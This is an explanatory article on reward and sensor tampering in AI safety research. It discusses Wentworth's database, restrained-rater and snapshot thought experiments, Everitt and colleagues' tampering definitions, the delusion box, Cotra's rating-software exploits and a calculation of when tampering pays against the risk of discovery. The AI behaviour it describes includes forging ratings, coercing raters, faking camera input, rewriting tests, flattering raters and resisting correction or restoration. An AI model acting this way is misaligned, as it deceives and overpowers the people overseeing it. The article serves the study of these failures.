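# Reward tampering and sensor tampering in three thought experiments: the thumbs-up database, the restrained raters and the camera snapshots

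## The three cases and the rating process they attack

Reward tampering means raising an AI system's recorded reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Sensor tampering means interfering with a sensor, or with whatever is in front of it, so that it shows a good outcome that has not occurred. Both matter to AI safety because developers train many systems on human ratings. People rate a system's behaviour as good or bad, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more frequent. A capable enough system might find a way to get good ratings without doing the work well.

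The three thought experiments come from *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue in which Eli Tyre questions John Wentworth. Both write about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want of them. In all three cases, developers have finished training an AI on human ratings, and the AI is now out in the world with a great deal of power, perhaps because it has improved itself or built successors. It plans for whatever it represents internally as "the process that produced the ratings". Wentworth offers three guesses at what that representation might be.

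It might be a model of a hypothetical person who looks at a few snapshots of the world, taken at certain places and times, and gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In this snapshot case, the AI optimizes what a camera at those places and times would see, and turns the rest of the universe into whatever helps produce those images.

Or it might be a model of the actual raters. In the restraint case, the AI locks them into mechanical suits that make their fingers always press the thumbs-up button.

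It might instead be a model of the place in the software where the button presses are stored. In that case, the AI takes over the rating software and fills the database with thumbs-up. Wentworth introduces this database case with the words "if we're luckier than that", but adds that the AI might go on to tile the universe with databases full of thumbs-up tokens.

The three cases are thought experiments about what an optimiser far stronger than the AI systems of 2023 might do. They rest on assumptions that Wentworth states and Tyre partly disputes.

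### Reward, reinforcement learning and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods that train a system using a number called a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the traditional arrangement. At each step the system, called the "agent", receives an observation from its environment and sends back an action, and the environment returns a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for picking actions, to maximize the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. In a video game, the observation is the picture on the screen, the action is a joystick move and the reward is the points scored.

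This process does not require the agent to want the reward, or even to have any notion of it. It adjusts the agent so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more likely. Such training may or may not lead a system to plan for reward, but the three cases assume that it does.

Optimisation means searching among options for the one that scores best on some measure. The training algorithm optimises when it adjusts the policy. The finished AI may also optimise when it compares plans by how well each would serve its target, which is what the AI plans to bring about, as the AI represents it. A weak optimiser picks from a handful of ordinary options, while a strong one also finds options that nobody thought to rule out, such as mechanical suits for the raters.

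Most tasks, unlike games, have no built-in score. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The designers would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. Christiano and colleagues therefore have people judge the behaviour instead. A rater (a person whose verdict on an AI's behaviour or its results helps to train the AI) watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The software stores each pair and its verdict in a database, except for pairs the rater couldn't compare.

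The agent does not train on these verdicts directly. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can afford to have people watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second neural network, a reward predictor, to assign rewards that fit the stored verdicts. If the predictor gives the first clip a total reward of $A$ and the second a total of $B$, it puts the probability that the rater prefers the first at

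$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+e^{B}}$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Chess ratings similarly convert a rating gap into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the predictor so that these probabilities match the database as closely as possible, while the agent trains on the predicted rewards and supplies new clips for the raters. With this set-up, people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. DeepMind (2017) reported that teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took around 900 pieces of feedback.

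Developers later applied the method to language models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, likewise describe its core as a model of human preferences that serves as the reward function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* reports that developers have used variants of the method to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and analyses how such training can favour behaviour that looks better to raters than it is.

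In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Random errors add noise to the signal without biasing it, whereas the passage that started the conversation between Tyre and Wentworth is about errors that bias it in a particular direction.

### From a tidy flat to a stored thumbs-up

Suppose a household robot tidies a flat while the owner is away, and its designers train it with a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down. What they want is a tidy flat. That is the intended outcome, and it reaches the training algorithm by a fairly long road:

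1. The robot works, and the flat ends up in some state or other.
2. A camera in the living room takes a picture.
3. A rater looks at the picture and judges whether the room is tidy.
4. The rater presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
5. Software stores the press.
6. The training algorithm reads the stored press and strengthens whatever behaviour led to a thumbs-up.

Steps 2 to 5 make up the measurement channel, which turns an outcome into a recorded reward. When the verdicts come from people, as they do here, "rating process" is a simpler name for it. The stored thumbs-up is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designers reward because it usually, but not always, accompanies the intended outcome. For example, if the robot pushes the laundry behind the sofa, where the camera cannot see it, the rater will press thumbs-up in good faith, and training will reinforce that behavior.

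Each of the three cases breaks into this chain at a different place.

| Link | In the flat | Case that seizes it | What the AI does there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the camera sees | The living room, from one angle | Snapshot case | Arranges the world to look good in the picture |
| The rater's judgement | "That looks tidy" | None | |
| The button press | A finger on thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Restraint case | Forces the finger |
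| The stored record | One more entry in a database | Database case | Writes the entries itself |

The row is empty because the AI doesn't bribe or persuade the raters in any of the three cases. In the snapshot case, their judgement still works, but the AI gives them a misleading picture. In the other two, their opinion no longer makes any difference, so the database fills with thumbs-up even if the people in the suits are horrified.

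The cases also leave out the reward predictor, which sits between the database and the agent in a real system of the 2017 kind. In such a system, false entries would affect training only after the predictor had learned from them. More importantly, the AI in these cases has finished its training. Step 6 no longer happens, so a database full of thumbs-up does not strengthen the AI's behaviour the way food strengthens an animal's habit of pressing a lever. The AI fills the database because high ratings, as it represents them, have become its target.

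### The occasion: point 20 of a list

Tyre was rereading Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above human level) to kill everyone. He told Wentworth that he really did not understand point 20 and that concrete examples might help.

Yudkowsky opens that point by calling human operators "fallible, breakable, and manipulable". He argues that raters make errors in regular patterns that could be described compactly. The best prediction of what a rater will press therefore includes the rater's mistakes. Yudkowsky considers this a fact about the environment, not about any particular AI, so it holds whatever kind of machine does the predicting. A system that learns faithfully from ratings learns the mistakes too. Yudkowsky also writes that the operators die if you "perfectly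 learn and perfectly maximize the referent of rewards assigned by human operators", which is the claim that gave Tyre trouble.

Tyre did not dispute that ratings contain biases. A reward model that is wrong in some places loses value in those places, but he asked why one that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" should cause a catastrophe.

Tyre had already tried one reading of his own. When raters judge an AI's outputs as it produces them, they miss some misrepresentations. Training reinforces those and discourages the ones the raters catch, so accidental misrepresentation gradually turns into skilled deception. Tyre considered a way around this, in which people score a fixed set of described outcomes and the developers train a reward model on the scores, so the AI gets no feedback on what fools the raters. But he noticed that the AI would learn to game the reward model just as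 it would have gamed the raters. Wentworth agreed that this problem is lethal too, but thought, as Tyre did, that Yudkowsky had something else in mind.

Wentworth starts his own answer by calling the word "bias" misleading, because it suggests data that are only slightly off. He holds that in many situations human ratings are spectacularly far from what people want. An approximation does no harm if it is roughly right everywhere, but a powerful optimiser will not stay in the region where it is right. The three cases are his deadly examples of what lies outside that region. In each, the ratings are perfect, or would be, but they no longer track what they were meant to track.

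The cases illustrate point 20's sentence about maximising rewards very well, but they have much less to do with the regular errors of raters. In the database case no rater makes a mistake, because no rater needs to be involved. The errors enter Wentworth's story earlier, during training, where they cause the pursuit of ratings to be rewarded slightly more than the pursuit of what the ratings stand for. Two neighbouring points on Yudkowsky's list are closer to the restraint and snapshot cases. In point 18 he argues that a reward signal is no reliable test of whether an AI did what its operators wanted, since an AI can also produce a high signal by deceiving, corrupting or replacing them. In point 19 he argues that no one knows a function of webcam input that picks out only safe worlds, because any given sensor reading is compatible with some environments that are lethal to people, whichever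 optimiser is at work.

### Tyre's label and Wentworth's objection

Tyre easily followed the examples. "These are classic reward misspecification AI risk stories," he replied. Reward misspecification means that the designers reward something that differs from the outcome they intend, as when they reward a tidy picture and get only the picture, not actual tidiness. Because the stories are so well known, Tyre expected training to guard against them. He thought the raters would give a terrible mark to any plan that involved seizing raters, so an AI that seized them anyway would show that the training had not worked at all.

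Wentworth agreed that the story resembles misspecification but answered that it "isn't quite" that, because part of the failure happens inside the AI, in how its concept of the rating process extends to situations that training never covered.

Just before he turns to the cases, Wentworth states the large supposition they rest on, which is that a reasonably strong AI directly optimises for human ratings. "Strong" means able to overpower a building full of people, or to rearrange the world around a handful of cameras. "Directly" means that the AI has a model of the rating process and searches for plans that score well by it. Tyre doubted that the systems of the day worked like that. He guessed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, was much closer to a pile of overlapping heuristics. By the end he thought he basically understood the argument and was willing to accept it about as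 far as he accepts any argument about superintelligence, though he thought things would probably turn out weird in ways he had not predicted.

Real systems have fooled raters on a far smaller scale. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot from the company's 2017 work that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

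## Reward tampering, sensor tampering and gaming an intact reward

OpenAI's robot hand earned approval for a grasp it never made. It changed no software and put no pressure on the raters, so whether it tampered with anything depends on the definition of tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) give the most careful definitions in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They circulated a first version in 2019 and later regrouped its categories.

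### The reward function and its inputs

A reward function is a rule that takes in information about the state of the world and returns a number for the agent to maximize. It is usually a program running on a nearby computer. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the implemented reward function, which is the program that actually runs, from the intended one, which would reward exactly what the designers want and may never have been written down.

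Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and let $\Theta$ stand for the adjustable settings, or parameters, of a reward formula $R$. The agent receives the observed reward

$$R_t = R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_t)$$

while the designers care about the intended reward

$$R^*_t = R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_*)$$

The two lines have the same state and formula and differ only in their parameters. The implemented parameters have a time index because they can change between steps, for example when the user corrects them or the agent tampers with them. If the reward comes from a trained predictor, as in Christiano et al. (2017), $\Theta^R_t$ corresponds to the predictor's weights, which change as it learns from new feedback.

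A change in the parameters is therefore not tampering in itself. Everitt and colleagues suppose that the user relies, often implicitly, on certain conditions under which the implemented function should eventually match the intended one. These conditions typically require the agent not to interfere with the program's source code or the feedback that trains it. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences that function by causing one of these conditions to fail. The definition requires no motive, so an agent that damages its reward program by accident has also tampered with it.

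The reward function can also be in perfect order and still receive bad information. Suppose it sees only an observation,

$$O_t = O(S_t;\,\Theta^O_t)$$

where $\Theta^O_t$ describes the condition of the sensors. An agent that inappropriately influences what the reward function learns about the world commits what Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering (RF is short for reward function). When the input comes from a sensor, this is sensor tampering.

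Everitt and colleagues draw these possibilities as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's actions to everything the actions can affect. The designers want the agent to gain reward by improving the world, which is the route $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. Tampering with the function uses the route $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$, and tampering with the input uses $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. If no route runs through some part of the process, the agent cannot gain reward by interfering there, so it has no incentive to. A route through that part doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive, because an arrow only shows that one thing *can* depend on another.

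To game a specification, an agent only needs to influence the state of the world in the ordinary way. The implemented reward parameters differ from the intended ones before the agent acts, and the agent finds a state that scores well under the implemented parameters but badly under the intended ones. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude this from reward tampering.

### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The board holds a diamond, three rocks and a goal area, and the agent pushes an object by walking into it from the next cell. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. In the 2019 version, the reward program sits on the board as well, in the form of two tiles that hold its parameters:

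$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

At the start $\Theta^R_{\text{diamond}}$ is $+1$ and $\Theta^R_{\text{rock}}$ is $-1$, which is what the user intends. Stepping on a tile flips its sign.

An agent that pushes only the diamond into the goal area gets an observed reward of 1 at each step, and the intended reward is also 1. If it first walks over the rock tile and then brings in the diamond and one rock, the observed reward rises to 2, while the intended reward falls to $1 - 1 = 0$. Each further rock adds 1 to the observed reward and subtracts 1 from the intended reward. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent therefore does best by walking over the rock tile and pushing everything it can into the goal area.

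Suppose instead that the designers had set the rock parameter to $+1$ by mistake. The agent would fill the goal area in the same way and collect the same reward, but this would be gaming, because the agent never changed the parameters. Someone who saw only the finished board could not distinguish this from tampering without finding out whether the designers or the agent had set the parameter.

In another variant from 2019, the agent has to learn from feedback whether the user likes rocks or diamonds. An expert in one corner of the board gives correct answers, and a fool in another corner is happy with anything. A naive reward model treats both people's answers as correct, so a visit to the fool sets both parameters to $+1$, and the agent usually earns more by asking the fool. The agent influences the feedback only by choosing whom to ask, without lying to or threatening anyone. In 2019 Everitt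 and colleagues treated this "feedback tampering" as a separate category. In the 2021 version they count it as reward-function tampering, on the grounds that the feedback shapes the implemented function.

A separate board illustrates input tampering. The agent and the reward function share a camera that shows the agent's cell and the eight around it. Certain tiles add a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped in front of the lens. The agent can cover all nine cells in the view with fake diamonds, walk to the goal area and collect the maximum reward. The fake diamonds also block the agent's own view, so it helps to memorize the route first. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could fake that camera's entire view and still see where it was going.

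Preventing one of these behaviors does not prevent the others. For example, an agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function gains nothing by flipping the rock tile, but it may still gain by taping over the camera.

### Wireheading and the delusion box

The older name for this family of problems, wireheading, goes back to experiments on animals. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains, at a site that Everitt and colleagues call the pleasure centre, and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a button. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep. Doctors have seen similar effects in patients treated with brain electrodes, and pleasure-giving drugs can work similarly.

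The same worry came up early for AIXI, a theoretical design for an optimal reinforcement-learning agent that no real computer could run in full. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau formalised the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of its environment. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which at first leaves observations unchanged. The agent can reprogram the box to output anything, and Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would do so.

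The reinforcement-learning agent does, because its reward is part of what it observes. It programs the box to show a reward of 1, the top of the scale, for ever. Ring and Orseau also work out how confident it must be that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than $P$. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, where the last term generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box after all. The agent will therefore reprogram the box at the latest when

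$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

That happens at a probability of two thirds if the expected honest reward is 0.5, and at about 91% if it is 0.9. An agent that already does well honestly may need to be surer of the shortcut, but for any honest reward short of perfect, it will take the shortcut if it is confident enough.

A goal-seeking agent also uses the box, writing itself the shortest string of observations that counts as reaching the goal. An agent rewarded for correct predictions feeds itself a sequence so regular that it can't mispredict it. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it seeks observations that teach it about the world, and it learns nothing from a program it wrote itself.

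Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent overwrites only its reward and keeps receiving all its other information, so it stays fully competent. They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's own code. Under some simplifying assumptions, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then has the same best policy as an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. The delusion box already gives it the maximum reward, and only the loss of its code can lower that reward. Such an agent would neglect its assigned task, as the rats neglected food, but unlike the rats it would protect itself well.

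The delusion box is a good model of an agent that escapes its task by controlling its own input. It is less helpful to an engineer diagnosing a failure, because the same box represents both a rewritten reward program and a doctored camera. Everitt and colleagues gave each kind of interference its own place in the reward process and added an intended function against which to judge it. Adding this function changes the concept, because tampering in their sense requires a user whose assumptions the agent breaks. Wireheading has no such requirement, since a rat can wirehead even if nobody wanted anything from it.

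The separation also makes it easier to see what a remedy does. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends making the agent's utility depend on its model of the environment. If the model is accurate, faked observations then gain the agent nothing, because the model represents a picture of a diamond as a picture. An agent with an inaccurate model can still go wrong, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair.

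### Borderline examples

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example of gaming, an agent that steered a boat in the computer game Coast Runners. The designers wanted it to finish a race as fast as possible, and to help it along they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks beside the track. The agent learned to go round in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. The reward was intact, because the hits were real and the program counted them correctly, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

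Bugs make gaming harder to distinguish from tampering. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but exploited a flaw in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Everitt and colleagues mention a flaw in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Both exploits consist entirely of moves the software accepts. But the robot's exploit is gaming, because it changes where the robot's body is and the reward function measures this correctly. The Mario exploit would be tampering, because it could change the score without the play that normally earns it.

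A chatbot might praise a user's bad poem because raters like praise. The rater reads the actual answer, likes it and presses thumbs-up. If the rater's standards stay the same, this looks like the boat again: the designers rewarded approval, and the agent won it without giving honest criticism. But if a long run of compliments gradually convinces the rater that a good answer is an agreeable one, later answers get higher marks for the same quality. The agent has then changed the standard itself, which is feedback tampering. The 2019 version of Everitt and colleagues' paper has a cruder example, in which a robot that finds rocks easier to collect tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy great luxury in the afterlife.

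In practice a single answer can involve both gaming and tampering. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this overlap in a similar case, a traffic system that might give people good directions to where they want to go or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. They see no clear distinction between satisfying users' preferences and influencing users to have preferences that are easier to satisfy. It seems better to reserve "tampering" for answers that change how the rater judges. One could object that flattery always tampers, since designers surely assume that ratings express an informed judgement. But if every mistaken rating broke one of the designers' conditions, every error that an agent induced would count as tampering, and almost nothing would count as gaming wherever people do the rating.

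The difference between gaming and tampering is clearer with a coding agent. Suppose the agent has to repair a program, and its reward is the share of automated tests that the program passes. It could write code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. This is gaming, because the tests still run as their author wrote them. The agent could instead open the test file and rewrite a failing test so that it always passes. This changes the grader, so it counts as reward function tampering under the definition of Everitt and colleagues.

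Even here, how to classify the edit depends on what the user assumed. If the task was to update both the program and its outdated tests, editing the test file is part of the job, and only an edit that makes a test meaningless breaks the user's conditions. If the real grader uses a separate copy of the tests, the edit changes neither the reward nor the implemented reward function, though it may be an attempt at tampering and worrying for that reason.

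Researchers disagree about whether specification gaming includes reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal specification "without achieving the intended outcome", and they treat reward tampering as one form of it. Everitt and colleagues treat gaming as separate from tampering. Everitt, Krakovna and Kumar co-wrote both works, so this is hardly a dispute between schools. Krakovna and colleagues use the term more widely because they have a broader idea of what a specification is. They include everything that physically embodies the objective, even preferences in a person's head, and also the designers' unspoken assumption that the agent can't touch any of it. An agent that proves this assumption wrong has therefore found a loophole in the specification.

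In 2019, Everitt and colleagues listed the robot hand that fooled OpenAI's raters as a real case of input tampering, because the hand controlled what the rater learned about the scene. Krakovna and colleagues use it as an example of gaming a reward model that had learned from misled people. Both descriptions are true, but "sensor tampering" is more informative because it identifies the camera as the thing to fix.

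### Where the three cases fall

Of the three cases, the database fits reward tampering best. If the AI's reward comes straight from the stored thumbs-up, writing false entries changes the output of the reward process, which Everitt and colleagues count as reward-function tampering. If a reward predictor learns from the database, the false entries are corrupted feedback. Their 2019 version includes a close parallel, AIgov, an imaginary AI that runs a city according to preferences its residents submit online. AIgov discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon it approves all its own actions. Under the 2021 definitions, the two database setups no longer have different labels, and both are reward-function tampering.

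All three cases differ in one respect from the setting that Everitt and colleagues model, in which an agent still receives rewards while it acts in the world. They leave agents that are trained in one place and deployed in another to further work. The AI in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* has already finished training, and their framework doesn't cover whether training would really make high ratings its target.

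The snapshot case is sensor tampering in the broad sense, since the AI controls what lies in front of the camera. It is harder to classify in the notation, because the AI may leave the camera's condition, $\Theta^O_t$, unchanged and change only the state of the world, as an honest agent also does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no clear boundary between the state of the observation function and the rest of the environment. A picture taped to the lens seems to be part of the camera, and a tidy room seems to be part of the world, but a stage set built to be seen from one angle could count as either.

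Wentworth's rater is *hypothetical* here, so the camera may exist only in the AI's model, in which case no device reports anything false. The scenes at those places might even be as pleasant as they look, with the disaster everywhere else. That version resembles the boat race more than the robot hand, because the AI achieves what its target literally describes, but the target covers only a few small patches of the world.

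The case of the restrained raters is the hardest to classify. Judged by its result, it is feedback tampering, because the recorded verdicts no longer reflect what the raters think. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* supports this reading. It calls a learning process biased if the agent can steer it through its choice of policy, whether by tricking a person into saying yes or by coercing them.

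Most examples of feedback tampering work through the person's mind, such as promising people luxury in the afterlife or giving them a drug that makes them approve of anything. The mechanical suits leave the raters' judgement intact but stop it from controlling the button. In the closest example from the 2019 version, a user trains a robot by pressing a button on its head, and the robot learns to bang its head against a wall. In the formal model, which has no symbol for the people inside the suits, the wall and the suits have the same effect on the feedback data.

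## The thumbs-up database: seizing the record

The AI in the database case only has to control the storage where the rating software keeps its verdicts. A stolen password, a flaw in the software or an administrator's account it was given for another job would be enough. The camera, the picture, the rater's judgement and the button all come earlier in the measurement channel, so none of them affects the result once the AI can write entries itself. It can record a thumbs-up without tidying a flat, making one look tidy or forcing anyone to press the button.

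This works because a stored thumbs-up looks the same whoever wrote it. Designers could have each rater's device add a digital signature to every press, so the AI would also need the signing keys to forge a rating. If the designers protected those keys well, the AI might find it easier to target the people holding the devices. Securing the database doesn't remove the AI's interest in high ratings, and some other ways of getting them are worse than forging database entries.

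### One full database, or a universe of them

Wentworth calls this the luckier case but doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that the AI's goal is easy to achieve. A database holds a limited number of entries, and an AI that wants them all to be thumbs-up could quickly change them without hurting anyone. It would not need to restrain the raters or alter anything outside the server. The developers would lose a working system, but they could switch the AI off, restore a backup and train another. They could not recover this way in the snapshot case, where the AI has turned everything outside the camera's view into material for better pictures.

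All this assumes that the AI lets them restore the backup. An AI whose target is a full database has a reason to keep it full, and people with backups are the most obvious threat. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent was in a similar position once it had its delusion box, because all it had left to do was protect its own code. How far the AI would go depends on how it treats small risks. If it maximises the probability that the database stays full, another layer of defence always helps a little, and the raters may end up no better off than in the suits.

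Whether the AI would go on to fill the universe with such databases depends, Wentworth adds, on "exactly how the AI's internal concept generalizes". Several concepts fit the same training history:

| What the AI's target might be | What the AI does | When it has finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The entry for its latest action is a thumbs-up | Writes one entry | At once, until its next action |
| Every entry in this database is a thumbs-up | Overwrites each thumbs-down | When no thumbs-down is left |
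| This database holds as many thumbs-up as possible | Adds entries, then storage | When it can add no more storage |
| As many stored thumbs-up as possible exist anywhere | Builds more databases | When it runs out of matter |

During training, an AI with any of these targets would have behaved in much the same way, because it couldn't write to the database and got a thumbs-up only when a rater pressed the button. The targets lead to different behaviour once the AI can write entries itself. An AI that builds databases everywhere leaves no room for people, so only the narrower targets count as "luckier", and nothing in the training data makes those more likely.

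### A button that stores the opposite

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, had described a similar case a year earlier. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to her 2022 essay on AI takeover, an imaginary company, Magma, trains a model named Alex on human feedback and automated rewards. Most of her argument is about how Alex might exploit its raters' biases and ignorance. In an appendix on "security holes", she points out that Alex's reward ultimately comes from a series of operations on Magma's servers, and that Alex might interfere with those operations instead.

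Alex could edit the log of its own actions before anyone reviews it, for instance by using hindsight to correct its failed predictions. It could produce output that looks like a routine instruction telling raters to enter a thumbs-up as an attention check. It could bribe an employee with ideas good enough to get the employee promoted. It could also change the rating software so that pressing "thumbs down" stores a "thumbs up", which is the example closest to Wentworth's.

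Cotra's swapped button would be harder to notice than a database that suddenly fills up, because the raters keep working and each press still produces one entry at the right time. Someone would have to compare the entries with what the raters remember pressing, or notice that the database had recorded no dislikes for a week.

Cotra nevertheless considers such acts more speculative than flattery and other soft ways of manipulating raters. One reason is that people would find them more blatant. A rewired button is easier to recognise as wrong than a biased answer, which a rater may read closely without seeing that it is bad. If Magma discovered such tampering, it would probably give Alex a large negative reward afterwards or start a bigger retraining project, and Alex would probably know that. An Alex that cares about immediate reward might go ahead anyway, while one with longer-term aims might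 hold back. The other reason is that opportunities may be rare with decent security, and Alex may nearly always find it quicker to raise its reward in more ordinary ways, which for Cotra still include a good deal of manipulation.

But Cotra argues that even a rare attempt matters, because Alex is still in training. If an exploratory attempt succeeds, the training algorithm receives a false thumbs-up and strengthens whatever inclination led Alex to try, which would make another attempt more likely. A later penalty would push the other way, but Cotra doubts that it would always undo the change. Alex could therefore acquire the habit by accident, whereas Wentworth's AI is already trained and starts out with the ratings as its target.

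### When seizing the record pays

A small sum shows how Cotra's two reasons work. Suppose an agent has 100 steps and gets a recorded reward of at most 1 for each. Honest work earns 0.7 a step, or 70 altogether. Tampering takes $k$ steps that earn nothing, and every step after that earns 1, for a total of $100-k$. Tampering therefore pays if

$$100-k > 70, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad k < 30.$$

An agent that needs 10 steps to get into the database finishes with 90, but one that needs 40 steps finishes with 60 and would have done better by working.

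With $N$ steps and an honest reward of $r$ per step, the condition becomes $k < N(1-r)$. Over 1,000 steps, the agent that earns 0.7 per step honestly gains from tampering if the break-in takes at most 299 steps. An agent that already earns 0.95 per step over 100 steps gains only if the break-in takes fewer than five. Tampering is therefore more attractive when the task is longer or the honest reward is lower.

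Impatience makes tampering less worthwhile. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before and the task has no end, tampering that takes $k$ steps is worthwhile only when $0.9^k > 0.7$, so it can take at most three steps. With a factor of 0.99, it can take up to 35.

Now add the risk of discovery. Let $p$ be the chance that someone catches the agent. Suppose that in this case it loses everything it gained by tampering and pays a further penalty $c$. Tampering then has an expected value of $(1-p)(100-k) - pc$, and it beats honest work if

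$$p < \frac{30-k}{100-k+c}.$$

If a break-in takes 10 steps and carries no extra penalty, the agent should try it when the chance of being caught is below about 22%. A penalty of 100 lowers this limit to about 10.5%, and a penalty of 1,000 to under 2%. Cotra's point about blatant acts implies a higher $p$ and $c$, and her point about rare opportunities implies a higher $k$.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a result for the opposite extreme, where tampering takes no time and carries no risk. They assume that one action is available in every situation and always produces the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions earn at most some $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1. The tampering action then beats every honest action by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however patient the agent is. With the figures above, the difference is 0.3. The result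 follows almost directly from the assumptions, which people try to make false in practice.

Wentworth's AI nearly satisfies them. Breaking into an ordinary database would take a negligible part of the time it has left, and if it can overpower the people who might catch it, $c$ is roughly zero. Its incentive to tamper then depends entirely on what it plans for, because the sum describes only an agent that chooses plans by their recorded reward. An AI that wants tidy flats gains nothing from a forged rating, whatever the value of $k$. Whether training produces agents that plan for recorded reward is a separate question, which researchers test in other ways.

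### Scoring plans by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues describe a way to remove an agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function without having to block access to it. In their method, which they call current-reward-function optimisation, the agent evaluates simulated futures using the reward function it has now. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on "Gödel machines", programs that can change any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward.

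An ordinary agent planning at time $k$ maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_t),$$

where each future state earns whatever the function in force at that time will pay for it, and $m$ is the last step. (Here $k$ is simply the present moment.) The modified agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_k).$$

Only the subscript on $\Theta$ differs. On the board with rocks and diamonds, an ordinary agent favors flipping the rock tile and then pushing in the diamond and one rock, because it forecasts a reward of 2 per step. The modified agent forecasts the same board but scores it by today's settings, under which the rock still counts as $-1$. That plan scores 0 and pushing in the diamond alone scores 1, so the agent leaves the tile alone. Similarly, a person might turn down a pill that would make them love counting grass, because by their present standards a life of counting grass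 is a waste.

If the reward function changes for some other reason, such as a correction by the user, the agent will then plan by the new function and may undo its earlier work. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account from agents that ignore it, and show the difference on a new version of the board. The reward settings start out wrong, favouring rocks over diamonds. One tile represents the user, and when the agent passes over it, the settings change to the intended ones.

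An agent that takes changes to its reward function into account predicts that visiting the user would make it collect diamonds. That outcome is worse according to its current, mistaken reward function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. It protects its reward function from both tampering and correction. An agent that ignores these changes plans as if its current function will guide all its later moves, so it has no reason to seek out or avoid the user. On this board, it passes the user tile, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

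Designers thus must choose between an agent that guards its reward function against accidents and one that lets people change it. Common training methods may already determine which kind they get. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that guard their reward function. Q-learning, which learns as if the best action will always follow, may produce agents that ignore changes to it.

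The guarantee also rests on assumptions about the reward function. The function must not affect the world directly. If other agents can read it, for example, an agent may want to rewrite it to look like a trustworthy partner. Rewards must depend on the state of the world at each moment, regardless of which function is in force then. For an agent that takes future changes into account, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next, or the agent may tamper with it to learn from the user's reaction.

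Even when all of this holds, the agent will pursue a mistaken reward function until someone corrects it, and it can still gain by faking the function's inputs. In the database case, whether the method works also depends on what counts as the reward function. Suppose a reward predictor learns from the database, as in the 2017 system. The current reward function is then the predictor with its present weights, and false entries would alter only future versions of it. An agent that scores its plans by the current predictor gains nothing from false entries, so the method works. But suppose the reward function reads the latest stored rating and returns it. The database is then part of the world that the function measures. The current function gives a perfect score to a database full of thumbs-up, so the agent fills the database with them and has no need to change the function's parameters.

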